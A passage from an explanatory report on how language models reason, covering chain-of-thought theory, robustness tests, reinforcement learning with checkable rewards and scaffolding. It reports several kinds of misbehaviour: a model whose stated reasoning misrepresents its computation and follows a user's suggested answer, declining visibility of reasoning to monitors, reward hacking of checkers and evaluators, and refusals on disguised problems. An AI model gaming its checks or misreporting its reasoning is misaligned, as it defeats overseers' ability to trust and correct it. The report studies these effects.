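where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The left side means that t(n) written steps are enough to imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, the model writes a token for each step the machine takes, recording what it wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the tape now, the model uses attention to look back through these records. The right side means that the model can't solve anything that needs much more memory than the steps provide.

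Feng and colleagues studied two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. A written solution to an arithmetic problem does one operation per line and copies the rest, so (7 + 5) × (6 − 4) becomes 12 × (6 − 4), then 12 × 2, then 24. Feng and colleagues proved that a five-layer network can write correct solutions of this kind for expressions of any length. But if TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most theorists believe, no network of fixed depth and reasonable width can give the answers directly once the expressions are long enough.

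Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for networks that round every number to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. With T written steps, such a network can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained small networks on four tasks. Addition with wrap-around, which is easy to do in parallel, needed only a few layers even without written steps. The other three tasks, which included rearranging five objects and squaring a number repeatedly, require one operation after another. On these, a few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but without the steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

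These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Feng and colleagues found that small networks could learn to write correct solutions from enough worked examples and still did well on somewhat longer problems, while networks trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. This is encouraging, but a general-purpose model rarely gets a complete set of worked examples for one procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use idealised attention and a slightly modified network. Being able to carry out any polynomial-time procedure doesn't help when nobody knows a fast procedure for the problem, as with the hardest SAT formulas in the previous section.

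### Whether errors must compound

Longer solutions also have more steps that can go wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) repeat a common argument that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, all 100 steps of a solution are right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

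This calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but a model can reread its work, identify a likely error and redo the step. If it makes errors at a rate of e per step and repairs a fraction c of them, the chance that all n steps end up correct is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With e at 1% and nine in ten errors repaired, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step solution succeeds about 90% of the time.

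| Steps | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

The chance of a correct solution still falls exponentially with length, so at any fixed rate of lasting errors, a long enough solution will almost certainly fail. But we cannot work out that length from the argument alone. Cutting the rate tenfold allows solutions about ten times as long. More accurate steps, better checking or both can reduce the error rate.

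Errors aren't independent. If 100 solutions of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, and the errors fall at random, about 37 solutions will have none. If the errors come in clusters of ten, because the model has misunderstood ten of the problems, 90 solutions will have none. Clustering therefore raises the share of error-free solutions, but a misunderstanding is harder to repair than an isolated error, since every later step may be consistent with it.

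An external checker makes the largest difference. Maier gives the length of Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, an unchecked proof of that length would be error-free only about four times in a hundred million. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps, so the model can retry each part until it passes.

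However, some evidence suggests that accuracy per step falls as the text gets longer. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in a single response, and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. In the models whose attention the team could measure, the middle and later layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. The leading closed models' accuracy fell less. Scaffolding can reduce this effect by giving each subtask a fresh context.

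### Sensitivity to wording

Some researchers doubt that writing out steps is reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that asking for steps merely constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning in its training data. But a model can imitate and reason at the same time, just as a pupil who accurately imitates long division gets the right quotient. A more useful test is whether the model still succeeds when a familiar problem is changed in ways that shouldn't matter.

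Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2024. They turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the difference was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant information lowered them far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. Such additions cut one small model's score by more than 65%, and showing models worked examples of the same question did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that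 the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning logically.

Newer models do much better on the same material. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 of these problems. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on the altered versions. Having the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust.

On harder problems, the results depend on the model and the change. Golikov and colleagues disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each one. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, but by around half for the weakest open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Some of the open models' failures may be due to the length limit, since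 responses that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Most of the disguises test whether a model can decode scrambled text, which is a different skill from mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) made more ordinary changes to olympiad-style problems, including rewording, renaming variables and adding distractions, and still found drops among leading models.

Questions with no answer remain a particular weakness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 school problems and found that stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording, but did badly on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with an impossible premise.

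This evidence suggests that models rely partly on what problems usually look like. School problems nearly always have an answer and rarely include irrelevant facts. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that models only match surface patterns, because such a model would lose far more than 1.3 points when the names and numbers changed.

### How far the steps reflect the computation

A correct chain of thought does not necessarily describe how the model got its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and its explanation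 came from the way people write about sums.

The same study compared the written steps with the model's internal activity. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64, as it wrote in its steps. In another case, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, which it could not do directly, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the steps changed to match it.

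The theory gives some reason to expect that written steps are more informative on harder problems. If a problem needs more sequential operations than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to store intermediate results in the text. On an easier problem, it may settle on an answer first and write the steps afterwards. Even on a hard problem, the text may leave out important parts of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes written reasoning as a useful but imperfect way to detect when a model intends to misbehave.

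Reading a model's written steps may be getting less useful. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that today's systems happen to reason in readable text, and that this may not last. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. The Dallas example shows how this is possible on a small scale, since Claude 3.5 Haiku looked up the state without writing it down. A lack of written steps is therefore no longer good evidence that a model is only recalling an answer.

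Users often can't see the original steps a model writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed developers' documentation in May, OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the full text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. A summary may be enough to check whether an argument is valid, but it is weaker evidence than the full text of how the model reached its answer.

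## Training reasoning by reward for checkable answers

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, but a plausible solution can still be wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR, trains the model on whether its answers are right. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same problem. They differ because there is some randomness in how it picks each token.
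2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software adjusts the network's weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely.
4. The updated model goes on to other problems.

Developers don't need worked solutions for the model to copy. They need hard problems, a reliable checker and a lot of computing power.

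### How much each attempt counts

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define the advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training pushes it up or down, as

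Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A rarer success counts for more. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is +3.87.

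Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so a bad step becomes more likely if the attempt ends with the right answer. The full formula also limits how far one update can change the probability of an attempt, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

An older method, PPO, trains another network to predict the reward from a partly written solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer online version of the same study, argues that this is hard for long chains of thought because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Carefully tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is simpler and needs less compute.

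If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success, and a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

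One possible remedy is to show the model a solution. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, Simon, Eble and Radons (2026) propose having a model work out the main idea behind a known solution, then training it to predict that idea from the problem alone. They have written software that does this for proofs in Lean, but have not yet tested whether it helps.

### Symbolic programs as judges

The rewards in this kind of training come from symbolic programs. For mathematics, DeepSeek's models put the final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of hidden tests determine whether the code works. For formal proofs, a proof checker can verify the model's attempts, as Lean did in training Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. A pretrained model that answers questions with no symbolic component may therefore have gained much of its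 skill from training in which symbolic programs checked its attempts.

The method of checking answers also determines which problems a model can train on. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because proofs in ordinary language are hard to check.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

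OpenAI had already trained o1 in this way, but DeepSeek gave the first full public account of the method. It trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The only rewards were for correct answers and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it checked its work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe this as the model developing its own strategies, although they also doubled the length limit at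 step 8,200, which gave it more room to reconsider.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected some of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them, and trained the base model on the results. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected examples. Guo and colleagues tested the model at each stage:

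| Stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
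| Final R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The readable solutions cost R1 almost 19 points on the AIME compared with R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning won back most of that.

R1 could not use tools such as calculators or search engines, and it had little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Today's leading models do far more. Public research in 2026 has changed the choice of training problems more than the basic training loop. *Composition-RL* (2026), for example, joins two problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the other. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

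### Whether training adds ability

In April 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without enabling them to solve new ones. Their evidence is based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

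pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To estimate it, researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

A base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve one 60% of the time and never solve the other.

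| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is six times as likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and solves almost every problem at 100. Users who can't check answers will prefer the trained model, while the base model is the better choice for those with a perfect checker and enough computing power for 100 attempts.

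Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model beat its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four others. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

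A base model given enough attempts might guess the right answer to a mathematics problem. Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where the code has to pass every test, and the pattern was the same there. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They may have judged the solutions a little leniently, because one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct contains two errors that cancel out. It writes 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024 and 805 for one that is 905, and still reaches the right answer, 73.

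Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit does not apply to every kind of further training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses are concentrated in problems the base model rarely solves, because correct attempts are too infrequent to show up reliably in training. Keeping the model close to the base model on those problems preserved the rare solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes that training shifts probability among strategies shared by all problems, so it may not apply to a model that learns to choose a different strategy for each kind of problem.

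### Evidence that training can add ability

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, created a task that the model could not have seen before. They first taught it functions that transform strings of letters, then trained it on combinations of those functions with reinforcement learning. If f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, then g(f(abc)) is "ccba". The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than any in training. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

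Yuan and colleagues also object to the evidence from pass@k, because a test can show little new ability if the base model can already solve most of its problems with enough attempts. Their model did not learn to combine functions when reinforcement learning covered only single functions. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed on problems that needed two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

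Other controlled experiments found that models can learn new combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a system of symbol-rewriting rules in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen. The trained model solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training generalised to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with new structures. But models learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeper ones, and still had trouble with expressions nested to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)).

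*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for reconciling these results. Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. A solution counted only if both its steps and its answer were correct. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

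*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, as we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' results, because school mathematics is common in pretraining data. The paper also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

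Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether training can produce a strategy that a model hasn't already seen. They gave models arithmetic problems written in scrambled symbols. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest by working backwards. No new strategy appeared. Models that had seen only one strategy stalled at about 50% to 60% on harder problems, however long they trained, while a model that had seen both learned which to use for each type of problem and reached at least 95% on both types.

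The outcome therefore seems to depend on several conditions. The base model must already have the basic skills, the training problems must require it to combine or extend them, and it must solve some of those problems at least occasionally. It must also have room to improve, which it lacks if it can already solve nearly every problem within 100 attempts. Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so they are better evidence for these conditions than for how much a leading model will gain.

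Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues regard combining known functions as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify it as an improvement to an old one. In the strictest sense training can never add anything, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, a model's ability depends on what it can do in a realistic number of attempts, and greater reliability can change that greatly. If a model can do each step of a 20-step solution but gets each one right only half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

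The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the dispute either. The argument was new, but a model could reach a new argument by combining known techniques, and its success does not show how much of its skill at combining them came from pretraining.

### Transfer to other subjects

R1's development gives some evidence of how well practice in mathematics and programming carries over to other tasks. The reinforcement learning stage focused on reasoning raised its AIME score by 15 points and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 66.1% to 70.7%. Its instruction-following score barely changed. The science gain may partly reflect direct practice, since R1's training problems included multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The large improvement on open-ended requests came later, when DeepSeek added general data and rewards based on human preferences.

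Transfer also depends on what the model already knows about the new subject. Zhang and colleagues placed problems with the same underlying arithmetic in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. When simple examples from the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer to it. With 1%, it transferred well, even to the hardest problems. A model that has learned to work through cases carefully in mathematics may therefore do the same in law or medicine, but only if pretraining taught it the basics of the subject.

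This may be one reason why the same training works better on some models than others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that this training has been less effective on Meta's Llama models than on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that several studies stress mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more focused text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone with the same total computing power by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

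### Gains from more training

More training can help for a long time, but the gains on new problems may be much smaller than the gains on the training problems. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
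| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, so by the end the model was probably learning a good deal that was specific to those 2,000 problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a much larger model, for more than 20 times as many steps, and its performance jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer solutions. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model when both get many attempts at each problem.

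Reinforcement learning was cheap for R1. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, or $294,000 including R1, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude the cost of training the base model.

Harder problems take much more computing power to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts, on average, to produce one success to learn from, and at one success in 10,000 it needs about 10,000. Extra computing power is therefore most useful on problems just beyond what the model can do reliably. As the model improves, developers have to keep replacing its training problems with harder ones.

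### Gaming the checker

Training can reward answers that the checker accepts but the developers did not want, a problem researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this when it used a neural network to score how helpful answers were. The scores rose during training while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It used no neural network to score reasoning problems.

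Rule-based checkers are harder to exploit, but they still have weaknesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. An answer matcher would also reward the AIME solution whose two errors cancelled out. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. DeepSeek tried to reduce this risk for one set of programming problems by having a model write programs that generate test cases. It used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept the remaining tests that exposed incorrect submissions.

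Checking a model's steps as well as its answer makes the reward harder to game. Zhang and colleagues found that adding rewards for correct steps reduced gaming and improved accuracy on complex problems. They could check the steps because they had generated the problems themselves and knew which quantities each step should calculate. That information isn't available for most real problems, but a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof without it. Unless the checker has a bug, a model can then earn the reward only by proving the statement it was given, though that statement may still be the wrong one.

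## Scaffolding, the programs built around a model

A program that checks answers is also useful after training, because the software around a model can run the model many times and keep an attempt that passes. Scaffolding like this doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement comes from how the software uses the model.

### Voting and checking

The simplest scaffold is majority voting, which asks the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Best-of-n sampling also makes several attempts, but it runs a checker on each one and returns one that passes. Suppose each attempt at a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Three votes give the right answer if at least two attempts are right:

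0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With a perfect checker, one right attempt is enough:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts | Majority vote | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 65% | 94% |
| 40% | 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 1% | 500 | Close to 0% | 99% |

A program that could check a bare "yes" or "no" could answer the question itself, without the model. The checker therefore needs supporting evidence to examine, such as a proof or an example.

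Taking more votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, every extra pair of votes makes the result worse. When there are more possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. For example, a right answer that comes up 40% of the time will usually win if six wrong answers come up 10% of the time each. This helps to explain why voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, and a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again.

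Real checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. Only about half the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that. If the checker accepted only one in 10,000 wrong answers, about 99% of accepted answers would be right.

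### Tree search over steps

Best-of-n discards a whole attempt even if only a late step is wrong. In the previous section's example of a 20-step solution, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If a checker can test each step separately, the scaffold can retry a failed step without starting again. Each step then takes two tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 40 tries.

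Often no program can tell whether a step is a good one. Tree search deals with this by keeping several partial solutions and moving between them:

1. Choose a partial solution to extend.
2. Ask the model for several possible next steps.
3. Estimate how promising each result is, and store them all.
4. Repeat until a complete solution passes the checker or the budget runs out.

Always choosing the highest estimate in step 1 can trap the search in a bad line of attack. A common rule, known as UCT, therefore gives a bonus to options that the search has rarely tried. It chooses the option with the largest value of

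average score + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this option, N is the total for all the options at that point, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried one option 90 times, with an average score of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The first gets 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the search tries the second one next.

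The estimates in step 3 serve the same purpose as a planner's heuristic. They are hard to make accurate even in a formal language, because a proof checker can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps complete the proof.

### Tools, memory and teams

With a code interpreter, the model writes a short program, the scaffolding runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model continues. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five on its own, but one line of Python can. The interpreter runs the program as written, so it can't correct a misunderstanding of the problem. If the model wrongly excludes the five small kiwis from the count, its program will do the subtraction correctly and still give the wrong answer.

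An agent can use many tools, and it chooses among them as it goes:

1. The scaffolding gives the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file.
3. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

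This basic loop is called ReAct. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares it with two more structured designs. In one, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In the other, a planner divides up the task, an actor does each part, and a rater reviews the work and can ask for revisions. The same model can fill all these roles with different instructions.

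Long tasks produce long records, which take more computation to reread at every step and can keep the model stuck on an early idea. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) built an agent that ends its own session when it stops making progress. A new session starts with an empty context but can query a database of every earlier idea, attempt and score. After the search had stalled for more than five attempts, a fresh start raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size. The team also had a second agent review old sessions and write advice for new ones. In 15 paired comparisons on a scheduling problem, the new session beat the previous best score within two attempts 73% of the time with advice and 33% without it. The second agent used a stronger model than the first, which may account for part of the gain.

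A team runs several agent loops at once, either on different parts of a task or on the same problem with shared notes. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared four agents with one, the four found good solutions sooner, but results for the same amount of money did not clearly differ. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, report larger achievements by teams of Gemini 4 agents. The teams reduced the computation in a quantum algorithm for modelling fusion energy by a factor of 11.8, and its memory from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338. Those figures compare new algorithms with old ones, so they don't show whether one agent with the same budget would have done as well.

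### Evolving programs

In evolutionary program search, a model proposes changes to programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the scaffold uses the best ones as starting points for more changes. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was the first system of this kind to make a discovery on an established open problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works:

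1. People write a scoring function and a skeleton program, leaving one important function for the model to improve.
2. The scaffold picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring short ones with high scores, and shows them to the model in order of score.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it and discards it if it takes too long or produces an invalid result. Otherwise the scaffold stores it with its score.

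FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid filling the database with near-copies of one program. It periodically deletes the worst half of the populations and replaces each with a new one started from one of the best programs in a surviving population.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added digit by digit, wrapping round at 3. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no other list can be included. For example, 02 is ruled out because 00 + 01 + 02 gives 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to n = 6, and for n = 8 there are far too many collections to try them all.

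FunSearch's skeleton built a cap set by repeatedly adding the allowed list with the highest priority, so the model only had to write the function that sets the priorities. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any previously known. It also raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program behind this second result and noticed that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically, a pattern that would have been much harder to find in a plain list of digits. Limiting the search to symmetric constructions raised the bound considerably further.

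AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop on a larger scale. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
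| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for a solution instead of writing one out directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of trials, each of which takes far less computation than the call. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to search widely, while later ones make small refinements.

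Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. It set a new record in 11 dimensions by finding a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969 multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Later researchers removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system that allows division by two.

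*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve later improved the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. One of these, R(4,19), is the smallest number of guests that guarantees either four who all know one another or 19 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 213 to 219. Earlier records mostly came from search programs that people wrote for a few cases at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve produced the programs for all nine. Google also uses the system for its own engineering, and by May 2026 it was a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

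People still contribute a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small sets of points in a finite plane of q² points that satisfy a condition about lines. Without hints, it found sets that left out only about q log q points. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it soon found sets that did. They found that it always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it, and that it was good at combining standard ideas but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new one.

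Evolutionary search also finds weaknesses in the evaluator, and these can inflate a system's score more when the system is better at searching. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that one signal-processing test gave high scores to programs that had not solved the task. Their own agent scored 0.93 on the faulty version, and the next best system scored 0.82. On the corrected version, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78.

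### How much of the ability is in the scaffold

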